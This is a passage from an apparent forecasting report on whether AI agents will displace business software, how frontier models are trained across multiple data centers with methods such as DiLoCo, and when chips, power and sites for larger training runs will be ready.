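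A company counts toward the 32 percent even if it has forgone only one feature. Most other measures show little or no loss to suppliers so far. In the 2026 Stack Overflow survey of programmers, which Malo and colleagues analyze, 13,338 respondents said what they build for internal use. Small scripts were the most common answer, at 77.3 percent, and only 18.6 percent were replacing paid suppliers. In the US national accounts, packaged products' share of software investment rose from 46.3 percent in 2022 to 49.6 percent in 2025, while the share for in-house software fell from 14.0 to 13.3 percent. However, statisticians value in-house software by developers' pay, so if the same staff produce five times as much with agents, the accounts won't show the increase.

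Installation counts for a few programs support the same conclusion. On one distribution service for Mac software, yearly installs of Postman, a tool for testing connections between programs, rose from 63,350 in 2019 to 139,258 in 2026. Installs of Bruno, an open-source rival, grew from almost none to 54 percent of Postman's. Bruno gained users without a net loss for Postman, although people who install a program don't necessarily pay for it.

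According to Columbus' *Software isn't dying, it's being repriced*, Salesforce reported quarterly revenue of $11 billion and its strongest quarter in four years in the late summer of 2026, one day after McKinsey's 32 percent figure made the news. Software share prices nevertheless fell in 2026, partly because investors feared AI would replace the products. A share price reflects the profits investors expect over many years, so it can fall long before customers leave. It also responds to interest rates and general sentiment.

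Renewals would be better evidence than share prices. Business software contracts often run for one to three years, so a company that decided in mid-2026 to build its own tool may keep its old contract until 2027, 2028 or 2029. Strong revenue in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about those years. The most useful data would include both users and revenue per renewed contract, because a supplier that loses a tenth of its users can offset the lost revenue by raising prices.

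The main reason to expect customers to stay is that a supplier does more than provide code. It spreads the cost of maintenance over thousands of customers, keeps up with changes in connected systems, and takes responsibility when something breaks. A company that builds its own payroll system and underpays 500 people has nobody else to hold liable. Agents may make a supplier's responsibility more valuable. IDC predicts that by 2028, 75 percent of the largest companies' contracts with suppliers will include liability clauses for agents' actions. When Gartner (2025) surveyed buyers in mid-2025, only 12 percent strongly agreed that agents would displace applications within two to four years.

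Faster changes have happened before. The number of new questions on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another, fell from 112,934 a month in 2022 to 986 in September 2026. But the decline began before ChatGPT, and leaving a free website is far easier than leaving a database that holds ten years of customer records. Stack Overflow's decline is a better guide to what could happen to small, self-contained tools than to large systems.

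Suppliers could also lose revenue without losing customers, because most charge per user. A company that lets agents do the work of 100 employees needs 100 fewer accounts. IDC (2025) predicts that pricing purely by user will be "obsolete" by 2028 and that 70 percent of suppliers will have to change what they charge for. "Obsolete" is too vague to test, but anyone can check price lists in 2028 to count the suppliers that still offer only per-user pricing.

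Malo and colleagues propose two dated checks. By 2028, comparable surveys should show whether the share of in-house builders replacing suppliers has risen above 18.6 percent. By 2031, the suppliers most exposed to replacement should face more pressure on user numbers, prices or revenue than less exposed ones. If agents keep improving and the direct measures of replacement stay flat through both dates, the strong form of their warning is wrong. They treat the near-disappearance of paid application software by 2036 as an extreme hypothesis and do not forecast it.

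### What Anthropic's revenue adds

Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, so its revenue is a rough measure of how much they will pay for AI. In late 2025, The Information reported that the company projected revenue of up to $70 billion for 2028. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had taken in $17 billion from July to September, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier. At that rate, its annual revenue would be $68 billion, so it would need almost no further growth to reach the top of its 2028 projection in 2027.

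The number of US businesses using AI grew by less than 50% over roughly the same year that Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold. Some of that revenue growth came from customers outside the US and some from business won from competitors, but most of the difference must come from businesses that already used AI and spent far more on it. Surveys that only count users don't measure this increase in spending.

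High spending on AI doesn't show that companies are abandoning other software. Software suppliers also buy a lot of AI, and Salesforce made Anthropic's Claude its default model in the same week as its strong results. When a customer uses an agent inside Salesforce, some of the money goes to Anthropic, but Salesforce keeps the customer. The total is still only about 1 percent of the $6.1 trillion that Forrester expects the world to spend on technology in 2027. Growth has slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, though at 47 percent a quarter the total would still grow almost fivefold in a year.

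### Slow diffusion and the productivity J-curve

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known argument for slow adoption. It distinguishes between inventing new AI methods, making useful products, deciding to use those products, and slowly reorganizing work around them. Better models speed up the first two stages but not the last two, which depend on how fast people learn, managers redesign jobs, and regulators and insurers accept new risks. Factories were similarly slow to benefit from electricity because their owners first had to rearrange them. On this view, most offices could be much the same in 2029 even if a model could do most office work in 2027.

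The data on depth of use fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument well. Executives use AI for an hour and a half a week, most businesses that have it use it in a few functions, and only 12 percent of US workers used generative AI every day in a typical week of November 2025. The argument is harder to square with the speed of adoption at large organizations, where the share scaling agents rose from 27 to 40 percent in one year, and with the heaviest users multiplying their spending. The share of smaller organizations scaling agents stayed at 22 percent, which suggests that the delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe are real but shorter for companies with money and technical staff. AI in business software may therefore spread quickly among a few thousand large companies and slowly among millions of small ones. IDC's prediction concerns only the large companies.

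The productivity J-curve, an idea developed by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains why a useful technology can seem to achieve nothing at first. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units a year. For two years, five of them redesign procedures, clean up data and train their colleagues, and output falls to 95. The firm gains valuable assets, but its accounts mostly leave them out, so measured productivity drops by 5 percent. In the third year, everyone returns to production and output rises to 110. Measured productivity jumps by 16 percent, which overstates the improvement because the earlier work made part of it possible. Plotted over time, the dip and the rise look like a J.

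Nine in ten executives report no effect on productivity, which may be because their firms are still at the bottom of the J-curve, because diffusion is slow, or because AI isn't much use to them. Most of the three years they were asked about came before agents could complete long tasks. Firms that reorganized early could help distinguish these explanations, since under the J-curve they should benefit first. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms using AI in more functions, and investing more in the changes around it, do better commercially. They are also more likely to have cut jobs because of AI, which only 2 percent of firms overall had done. This favors the J-curve a little, but successful firms can also afford more AI, and the study can't separate cause from effect.

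The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent over the next three years and to reduce employment by 0.7 percent. Their employees expect employment to rise by 0.5 percent. A productivity gain of less than half a percent a year is hard to reconcile with IDC's forecast that agents will run most processes at 60 percent of the largest companies by 2029. Either the executives are too cautious, or the companies IDC counts as "AI-first" will have changed much less than the term implies.

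## How one model is trained across several data centers

Training one model across several data centers depends on a handful of developers, while the spread of agents through business software depends on millions of companies. The developers can calculate much of the difficulty in advance from how much data the sites must exchange and how fast the links between them are.

### Why a developer would split a run

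Companies train one model across several data centers mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. In the US, a request to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid takes over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, published in October 2025. The grid has about 76 gigawatts of spare capacity if data centers throttle their chips for 22 hours a year, but it is scattered. The best location Epoch AI found, next to a gas plant in Maryland, had about 800 megawatts. Power companies also prefer to spread their risk over several medium-sized customers, because it would be hard to find a new buyer for several gigawatts if an AI company went bankrupt. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reported in March 2025 that companies were already quietly distributing training for lack of power.

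A developer may also have enough chips, but in different places. It acquires them over several years, and new chip generations don't reach every site at once. Microsoft built its network partly to connect its newest data centers with older supercomputers.

### One training step at several sites

Each training step uses one batch of text to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. The simplest way to divide a step among sites is data parallelism, in which every site has a full copy of the model and works on different text:

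1. The developer divides the batch among the sites in proportion to their computing power.
2. Each site runs its copy on its share and computes a gradient. This is a list with one number per parameter, which shows how the error would change if that parameter rose slightly.
3. The sites exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Every site applies the same average to its copy, so the copies stay identical.

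For *M* sites with equal shares, the update is

θ ← θ − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_M) / M

θ stands for the parameters, g₁ is the first site's gradient, and η is a small number that sets the size of the change. Suppose a parameter is 0.50, two sites compute gradients of 0.2 and 0.4 for it, and η is 0.1. The average gradient is 0.3, so both sites change the parameter to 0.47. A single site that processed the whole batch would have got the same result, so data parallelism can slow training but doesn't reduce the model's quality. Real training runs use a more complicated rule for the size of each change, but they apply it to the same average.

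Developers can also split the calculations inside the model among chips, for instance by giving each chip a few layers. The chips must then exchange results many times within a step, so developers usually split the model this way only within a site and use data parallelism between sites.

### What each exchange costs

A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, has a gradient of 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. How much sending it between data centers slows training depends on how long each training step takes.

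Epoch AI estimated how long each training step could take in a hypothetical ten-gigawatt run on 2,000 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A larger batch, meaning more text per step, gives a more accurate gradient, but beyond a certain size the extra text hardly helps, so a developer can't keep enlarging the batch to reduce the number of steps. Epoch AI puts that size at 1.1 billion tokens for this run, by extrapolating from much smaller runs. The run would then need about 1.8 million steps, and each could take 4.8 seconds if the run had to finish in 100 days.

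| Link | Time to send 2 terabytes | Compared with a 4.8-second step |
|---|---|---|
| Home internet upload, 60 megabits per second | 3 days | 56,000 times as long |
| 100 gigabits per second | 160 seconds | 33 times as long |
| 10 terabits per second | 1.6 seconds | A third as long |
| One pair of optical fibers, 51 terabits per second | 0.3 seconds | 7 percent as long |

The last row uses Epoch AI's figures for current equipment, which sends 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second through each fiber pair. At that rate, one pair is nearly enough to train a trillion-parameter model at two sites without a noticeable delay, and a standard cable contains 144 pairs. The sites can also reduce the delay by sending the gradient for the model's last layers while still computing it for the earlier ones.

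The distance between data centers adds little delay to training. A signal takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of fiber, so it would need about 6 milliseconds to cover the 700 miles between Microsoft's sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta. That delay would barely slow training if the two sites exchanged gradients once every few seconds. Microsoft nevertheless calls the speed of light "a key bottleneck", which makes sense inside a data center, where chips wait for one another many times per step.

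Epoch AI applied the same reasoning to a larger case, in which 23 sites on a 4,800-kilometer ring train a model with 72 trillion parameters. Neighboring sites would need a connection of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Each exchange would take about 220 milliseconds, including 24 for the signal delay, and together the exchanges would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days. The network would cost about $410 million, compared with about $90 billion for the data centers without their chips. Even at ten times that cost, the network would add less than 5 percent to the $90 billion. Getting permits to lay cable across many states is probably a bigger obstacle than the cost.

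### Exchanging less often with DiLoCo

Developers without fiber of their own can let each site train alone for longer. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the best-known way of doing this at Google DeepMind. The name is short for "distributed low-communication". One round works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each site trains its copy for *H* steps on its own text without contacting the others. Site *m* ends up with parameters θ_m.
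3. The sites average their total changes, which gives Δ = average of (θ − θ_m).
4. An outer update applies Δ to the shared model, and all sites continue from the result.

The outer update is

v ← μv + Δ

θ ← θ − α(Δ + μv)

The term *v* is a running memory of the changes from earlier rounds, μ sets how slowly that memory fades, and α sets the size of the update. With α = 1 and μ = 0, the new model is the average of the sites' models. Setting μ above 0 gives a much better model.

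In the original experiments, training across eight groups of chips worked as well as ordinary training with 500 times less communication. If sites training a trillion-parameter model exchanged updates once every 500 steps, a 100-gigabit link would add 160 seconds to every 40 minutes of training, or about 7 percent. Exchanging updates at every step over the same link would make the run more than 30 times as long.

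DiLoCo isn't mathematically equivalent to training at one site, because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Averaging copies that have improved in different directions may produce a worse model than training a single one on all the text. Researchers have to test whether this happens. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) found strong results with two or four groups, but eight groups did not match the efficiency of ordinary training in a shorter run.

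*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) tested how DiLoCo performs as models grow. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), it found that DiLoCo becomes more effective with size and in some settings beats ordinary training. However, most such comparisons measure how well a model predicts text, and *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) noted that researchers had hardly studied how the models perform on other tasks after fine-tuning.

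### Overlap and compression

The original DiLoCo leaves the link between sites idle for hundreds of steps and then sends the whole model at once. A 2025 successor, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and sends them in turn. The sites keep training while a fragment is being sent and merge the result a few steps later, which hardly affects quality if the delay is short.

If the sites send one of 24 fragments at each step, every fragment is updated once every 24 steps. Assuming steps of 4.8 seconds, a trillion-parameter model would then need a steady 140 gigabits per second in each direction. Ordinary data parallelism would need about 3.3 terabits per second, even if the sites trained without pausing. Streaming DiLoCo also reduces each value from 16 bits to 4, which would cut the 140 gigabits per second to 35.

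In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated a 1,000-kilometer fiber link to test how far this compression can go. On a small test task, 5 bits per value were enough, and the link could carry three times as many values as with 16. At 4 bits, the error was 1.8 percent higher after 40 rounds and 86 percent higher after 640. The error grew because the central computer kept an exact model while the sites applied a rounded update, so their copies slowly drifted apart. When the central computer applied the rounded update too, the extra error disappeared. Each block of 32 values also shares a number that sets their scale, and these numbers have to arrive intact, because an error rate of one in a million in them was enough to ruin a run.

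The test model had only 22,000 parameters, and a language model with 70 million tolerated even 1 bit per value early in training. Neither result is much evidence about the final weeks of a frontier run, when improvements are small and rounding errors might matter more. Reddy identifies the effect of rounding at that stage as the missing measurement.

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, presented in 2026, relaxes the requirement that all copies of the model match exactly after each exchange. Sites partly mix their copies while they keep computing, then pause briefly to bring the copies closer together. In tests on models with up to a billion parameters, this method kept the chips busier than DiLoCo did, and training progress was comparable or nearly so.

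### Training through hardware failures

In all of these methods except the last, one slow or broken site can hold up the rest. The most developed answer comes from the Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Its method splits the chips into independent groups, and a central program on ordinary processors merges their work. The program can proceed as soon as one group has reported. It uses any spare time to wait briefly for others, then weights each group's contribution by how much text it has processed:

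weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

A group that was offline counts for nothing in that round and catches up later.

Handling chip failures matters more as runs get larger. If each chip fails once a year on average, a system of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. In simulations of that case, eight independent groups of chips spent 88 percent of their time on useful training. Google's existing method, which drops the broken chips and continues, reached 58 percent. The public announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), instead compares the 88 percent with 27 percent for conventional training, a less fair comparison because the 27 percent is for a system that stops completely at every failure.

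The loss of quality was small. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, averaged 69.8 percent on text benchmarks with eight groups and 70.1 percent with ordinary training. On image benchmarks, it scored 58.8 percent with eight groups and 58.7 percent with ordinary training. Results were similar for models that use only some of their parameters for each token, as many frontier models do.

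Google DeepMind also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Douillard reports that this was more than 20 times as fast as conventional training. A single exchange of the full model over these links would take 40 to 100 seconds, so conventional training would have spent nearly all its time waiting. The speedup shows that developers can now train a model across distant regions over links that many data centers already have.

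The experiments are also relevant to developers that want to use chips they already have elsewhere. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team mixed two generations of Google's chips, with the slowest groups running 18 percent behind the fastest, and deliberately added some further variation. When the system waited for every group, the chips were busy only 84 percent of the time. When it never waited, they were always busy, but the image score fell from 37.6 to 25.7 percent. A short wait kept the chips fully busy and gave a score of 37.0 percent. In another test, the team doubled the number of chips for half of the computation, to imitate borrowing extra chips overnight. Training took 25 percent less time with the new method, but slightly more time with the conventional one, because reorganizing and slow links cancelled out the benefit of the extra chips.

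No one has publicly tested this near frontier scale. The 5-billion-parameter run took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is less than 1/3,000 of the compute used to train Grok-3. The trend with model size suggests that DiLoCo would still work at frontier scale, but a developer would be risking billions of dollars on an extrapolation, and it could avoid that risk by buying enough fiber.

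### Reinforcement learning

The part of post-training that rewards a model for solving problems is easier to spread across data centers. A central site keeps the model and updates it. Remote sites receive a copy, use it to generate attempts at problems, and send the attempts back. At 50,000 tokens per attempt and 4 bytes per token, 100,000 attempts take up 20 gigabytes, about a hundredth of the size of the gradient for a trillion-parameter model. The remote sites need new copies of the model from time to time, but these travel in one direction, and the sites can keep working with a slightly old copy while they wait.

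Epoch AI expects that much of the computing in a ten-gigawatt cluster would go to this kind of work and to producing synthetic data. Developers may therefore spread more and more of their training across sites without doing multi-data-center training in the strict sense, because remote sites that only generate attempts don't compute updates to the model.

### What developers have disclosed

Google has documented the clearest cases. *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models, describes training Gemini Ultra on groups of 4,096 chips in multiple data centers. The chips within each group split the model's calculations, while different groups processed different data, a method called data parallelism. All the chips updated the model together at every step, and they spent 97 percent of the time on useful new steps. Google did not say how many chips or data centers it used, or how far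 apart the data centers were.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same approach for a later family of models, with groups of 8,960 chips. The chips were computing 93.4 percent of the time. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (June 2026) compares this with the earlier 97 percent, but 4.5 percent of the computed steps were repeats, so counting only new steps would give about 89 percent. Google attributes the lost time to hardware failures, which happened several times an hour, and not to the links between data centers.

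Google again did not say how far apart the data centers were. Epoch AI suspects from the likely size of the run that the chips were in two to four neighboring buildings, perhaps on one campus in New Albany, Ohio. If so, Google has shown that a frontier model can be trained across separate buildings, which is much easier than training one across separate regions.

OpenAI has disclosed less about GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. In a video two months later, its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that one cluster did not have enough computing power, so "we had to go to multicluster training," according to the transcript in *GPT 4.5*. A cluster is a set of connected chips, and two clusters can be in the same building. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* mentions only Microsoft's Azure supercomputers and does not give their locations.

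In November 2025, when Microsoft announced the link between its Wisconsin and Atlanta sites, Azure's technology chief, Mark Russinovich, said that developers need to train across multiple regions but that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". This suggests that GPT-4.5 was not trained across regions, since OpenAI trained it on Azure and Russinovich would probably have known. Microsoft says it has deployed 120,000 miles of fiber for the network, which it designed for models with hundreds of trillions of parameters, but it did not name any model trained across the two sites.

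In May 2025, Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart, according to Epoch AI. This is the largest known long-distance experiment. The model was far larger than Google DeepMind's 12-billion-parameter model, but the experiment only tested the method and did not produce a frontier model.

### Runs over the public internet

Volunteers and small companies have trained models on computers connected over the ordinary internet. In the OpenDiLoCo experiment, the computers were in three countries on two continents, and they still spent 90 to 95 percent of the time computing. In late 2024, Prime Intellect, the company behind the experiment, released INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens with computers on three continents. Training it took roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP, while Grok-3, released a few months later, took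 more than 1,600 times as much.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found that the computing power used in decentralized training runs was growing about 20-fold a year. Frontier runs have grown four- to fivefold a year, so decentralized runs would catch up between mid-2029 and mid-2030 if both trends continued. Epoch AI considers this technically feasible but doubts that it will happen this decade. Better algorithms can make up for slow connections, but someone would still have to assemble as many chips as the richest companies own.

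### The case for a single site

The best argument against splitting a training run is that developers may not need to. Epoch AI showed that a distributed run would be affordable, but still expects companies to prefer a single large campus whenever they can get the power. Every long link between sites can fail, and engineers have to coordinate saving, scheduling and recovery across them. A single campus can also run any method designed for distant sites, and if researchers invent a better method that needs too much communication for distant sites, it can run that too.

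A single site, such as Microsoft's in Atlanta, can already handle far larger training runs than GPT-4's, and the developer Crusoe says it designed a campus in Wyoming to grow to ten gigawatts. Epoch AI expects companies to spread training across distant sites mainly for clusters above ten gigawatts. The newsletter Data Center Richness expects distributed computing to supplement the giant sites without replacing them.

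This argument is weaker for an individual developer than for the industry. A company gains nothing from the world's largest site having enough chips if that site belongs to a competitor or is busy serving customers. OpenAI split GPT-4.5's training because no single cluster had enough computing available, and that can happen at any size. So single sites are a good reason to doubt that long-distance training will be routine by 2029, but not to doubt that anyone will do it.

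### Which versions of the forecast have come true

| Version of the forecast | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Several data centers jointly train a frontier model that reaches the market | Met by Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023 |
| The same, with sites hundreds of kilometers apart | Open: Microsoft has built a network for it and Nvidia has tested it, but no developer has named such a model |
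| A developer trains a frontier model with DiLoCo or a similar method | Open: Google DeepMind's run across four regions had 12 billion parameters |
| A group trains a frontier model over the public internet | Open, and unlikely before 2030 |

Google has already trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers, so the more useful forecast for 2027 to 2029 is when a developer will train a model across data centers that are far apart. This needs no new algorithm, and the fiber costs little compared with the data centers, so the date depends mostly on whether a developer runs out of power or free chips at its best site. Outsiders might not learn of it promptly. Three years after Gemini Ultra, Google still hasn't published how far apart its data centers were, and a company that trained a model across half a continent in 2027 could disclose as little.

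## When the chips, power and sites will be ready

How soon a developer needs more than one site depends on how fast the largest runs grow compared with the largest sites.

### The size of a run

The number of operations in a training run is

FLOP = chips × speed × utilization × time

Forecasters usually count chips in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is enough AI hardware to match the top speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Utilization is the share of this top speed that the chips reach while training. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the hardware supplement to *AI 2027*, assumes 30 to 40 percent. That is much lower than the 93 percent of the time that Google's chips spent computing for Gemini 2.5, because even a busy chip rarely works at its top speed.

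Epoch AI projects that Hyperion, a site Meta is building in Louisiana, will have about 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. If Meta used all of them for one run of 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 35 percent utilization, the run would take

3.7 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP

The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI, so the Hyperion run would be 22 times as large. It would still be below the trend. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and frontier runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would reach about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP by April 2028, when the Hyperion run would end.

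Chip speed and the number of chips could each change the result by about a factor of two. The speed of 10¹⁵ is for 16-bit calculations, and chips are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so a developer that trained entirely in 8-bit could double the total. The number of chips could also be lower. Epoch AI expects Hyperion to have 1,676 megawatts for its computing equipment, or about 450 watts per H100-equivalent, while OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, needs about 810 watts per H100-equivalent. With chips like Abilene's, Hyperion would have only 2.1 million H100-equivalents, and the run would shrink to 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The projection therefore depends on a new generation of chips arriving in large numbers. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia has begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but Epoch AI had recorded no sales of it by the end of July 2026.

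### What *AI 2027* expected

Dean expected the leading AI company to complete a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by March 2027. That run would be nearly twice as large as the Hyperion run and end about a year earlier. The estimate assumes that the world has an average of 38 million H100-equivalents during the run, and that the leading company uses 14 percent of them and devotes 36 percent of its share to training. This leaves 1.9 million H100-equivalents for a year of training.

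No single site had that many in late 2026. The largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, which SpaceX has owned since its merger with xAI. It had 1.475 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, and would take almost 15 months to perform 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP at 35 percent utilization. A company could finish sooner by using several sites, and Dean's total includes post-training, which is easier to split across sites.

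The table compares Dean's forecasts with later estimates, mostly from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The figure for chips at the end of 2026 assumes that sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, as they have since 2024. The figure for OpenAI's average assumes that its computing power quadrupled during 2026, as Epoch AI expected in May.

| | Forecast from April 2025 | Later estimate |
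|---|---|---|
| AI chips worldwide, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million of them running |
| AI chips worldwide, end of 2026 | 40 million | About 53 million sold |
| Leading company's average for 2026 | 4 million | About 3.7 million (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's power, end of 2027 | 10 gigawatts | "Low double-digit" gigawatts (OpenAI's own forecast) |
| Largest run finished by May 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4, two months later) |
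| Largest run finished by February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | No larger run known |

Dean's chip forecast was close, and if anything too low. The forecasts for the largest runs look too high, although companies now disclose so little that a larger run could have gone unnoticed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* offers an explanation other than a chip shortage. Developers put much of their computing power into experiments to find better training methods, because they want to be sure of a method before committing to a very expensive run. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but it wasn't clearly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. A company's chip supply therefore limits the size of its largest run, but doesn't reliably predict how large a run it will choose to do.

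### How Epoch AI tracks the sites

Epoch AI finds sites through news, company announcements, social media and satellite images. Its researchers then study images of each site along with permits and company statements, according to its *Methodology*. Chillers and cooling towers are the most useful things in the images because they are impossible to hide at a site with a gigawatt of chips. Their size shows how much heat the site can remove, and therefore roughly how much electricity its computers can use. When a company has disclosed its chips, the researchers instead multiply the number of chips by the server power per chip, which is more reliable. They convert power into H100-equivalents using the efficiency of the best-selling chips.

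Epoch AI dates the start of construction from land clearing or permits. It assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after workers finish its roof, which allows time to install and connect the equipment. If there is no sign of cooling or power equipment by then, it doesn't count the building as operating until there is.

The power estimates can be well off. A chiller's real capacity may be twice or half what the model gives, depending on how fast its fans run. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that about 80 percent of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to analyze the images, so outsiders can check the calculations more easily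 than the observations behind them.

Satellite images also can't show what the chips are doing. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings as one data center even if no network connects them, and warns that a site may run many jobs at once or serve several customers. SpaceX, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor all use Colossus 2, so its size of 1.475 million H100-equivalents doesn't show that anyone has trained a model on that much hardware.

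### The timetable for 2027 and 2028

Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for power at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record for computing capacity grew faster, doubling every seven months (3.3-fold a year), because newer chips do more computing per watt. When Epoch AI simulated the errors in its data, yearly growth in computing capacity ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold.

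The next table combines Epoch AI's June projections for computing capacity with its September projections for power. The power figures cover only the computing equipment.

| Expected date | Site | Power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | |
| October 2027 | Goodnight (Google) | | 2.0 million |
| November 2027 | QTS Cedar Rapids | | 3.5 million |
| January 2028 | Hyperion (Meta) | 1,676 MW | 3.7 million |
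| March 2028 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,925 MW | 1.7 million |
| May 2028 | Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | 2,263 MW | |

Cedar Rapids is missing from the September list of expected power records, so Epoch AI may have changed its size or date. New Carlisle would have more power than Hyperion but less than half the computing capacity, because Amazon's chips there are less efficient.

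In June, Epoch AI expected no site to have clearly more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. In late November, no site did, and the second-largest, Abilene, had 1.02 million H100-equivalents.

The power record would rise from 946 megawatts in June 2026 to 2,263 in May 2028, doubling only about every 18 months. Some of the missing growth could come from sites that nobody has started yet, since the fastest builders can go from bare land to a gigawatt in about a year. But Epoch AI looked at every known site that might set a record and concluded that growth through 2028 is unlikely to be faster than the trend.

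### How the first gigawatt forecasts turned out

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) listed five sites that would probably reach one gigawatt in 2026 and gave a month for each. Whether the sites meet that schedule is a test of how far to trust the dates for 2027 and 2028.

The list used total facility power, which includes cooling and is 20 to 50 percent higher than the power for computing equipment alone. Epoch AI's later figures mostly cover the equipment alone, so the third column adds 20 to 50 percent to them.

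| Site | Forecast | Later estimate of total power | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 1.1 to 1.4 GW in late March | About two months |
| Colossus 2 | February | 1.1 to 1.4 GW in mid-June | Up to four months |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March ("borderline") | 0.8 to 0.95 GW in late November | More than eight months; not there yet |
| Meta Prometheus | May | 0.8 to 1.0 GW in late November | At least six months; probably not there yet |
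| Abilene | July | 1.0 to 1.2 GW in early November | Up to four months |

All five sites were late, with a median delay of about four months. Epoch AI expects its dates for the largest sites to be accurate to within three months about 80 percent of the time, so the delay at New Carlisle could be a measurement error. If the errors were random, though, some sites should have appeared early. Fairwater Atlanta may be smaller than Epoch AI first thought, and not late.

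The forecasts of size were more accurate. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and it did. Colossus 2 also reached more than twice the computing capacity Fairwater Atlanta had in late 2025, as Lee had predicted.

The forecasts in the list were made only two to eight months ahead, and forecasts for 2028 have more time to go wrong. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Microsoft to complete Fairwater Wisconsin by September 2027, and a year later it had moved the date to the second quarter of 2028. Epoch AI still expects Meta's Hyperion to reach about two gigawatts in January 2028, but Quartz (2026), citing IEEE Spectrum, reports that Meta will complete a two-gigawatt first phase by 2030. A 100-day training run at Hyperion would end in August 2028 if the site is four months late, and in December 2028 if it is eight months late.

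### Why very long runs waste effort

A developer can also do a larger run by training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. But a long run commits the developer to the methods and hardware it had at the start. If both improve quickly, a competitor that starts later can have a better model by the same date.

Suppose a developer has to finish by a fixed date, and the value of a day of training grows at a continuous rate *g* per year. A run of *d* years has to start *d* years before the deadline, when each day was worth less by a factor of e^(−gd). The value of the whole run is then proportional to

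d × e^(−gd)

which is highest when *d* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year, and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. Together that is a 4.05-fold improvement, so *g* is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or about 1.4. The best length is therefore about 0.715 years, or 8.6 months.

By this formula, a 12-month run is worth only 6 percent less than one of 8.6 months, while an 18-month run is worth 30 percent less. Developers can also add new chips during a run, which weakens the hardware part of the argument. But faster research shortens the best length. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the formula would give just under six months.

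If training runs kept getting longer at the same rate, they would reach the limit around May 2027, though Epoch AI's range is August 2025 to September 2029. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, and longer runs contributed a factor of 1.4, so the combined speed of the chips had to grow only about 3.6-fold a year. Once runs stop getting longer, that speed has to grow fivefold a year to keep the trend going, and after two years a developer needs twice as many H100-equivalents as it would if runs had kept getting longer.

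The record for computing capacity at a single site has grown 3.3-fold a year, which is almost enough for training runs that grow 3.6-fold a year but not for runs that grow fivefold. If that limit holds, the largest runs will have to grow more slowly or use more than one site. This makes training across distant sites more likely in 2028 and 2029, provided developers still want to follow the trend.

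### What could hold up construction

Developers sometimes delay training runs by choice, as Anthropic did with its next model in November 2026. Otherwise, the main risks to the schedule are power, chips and money.

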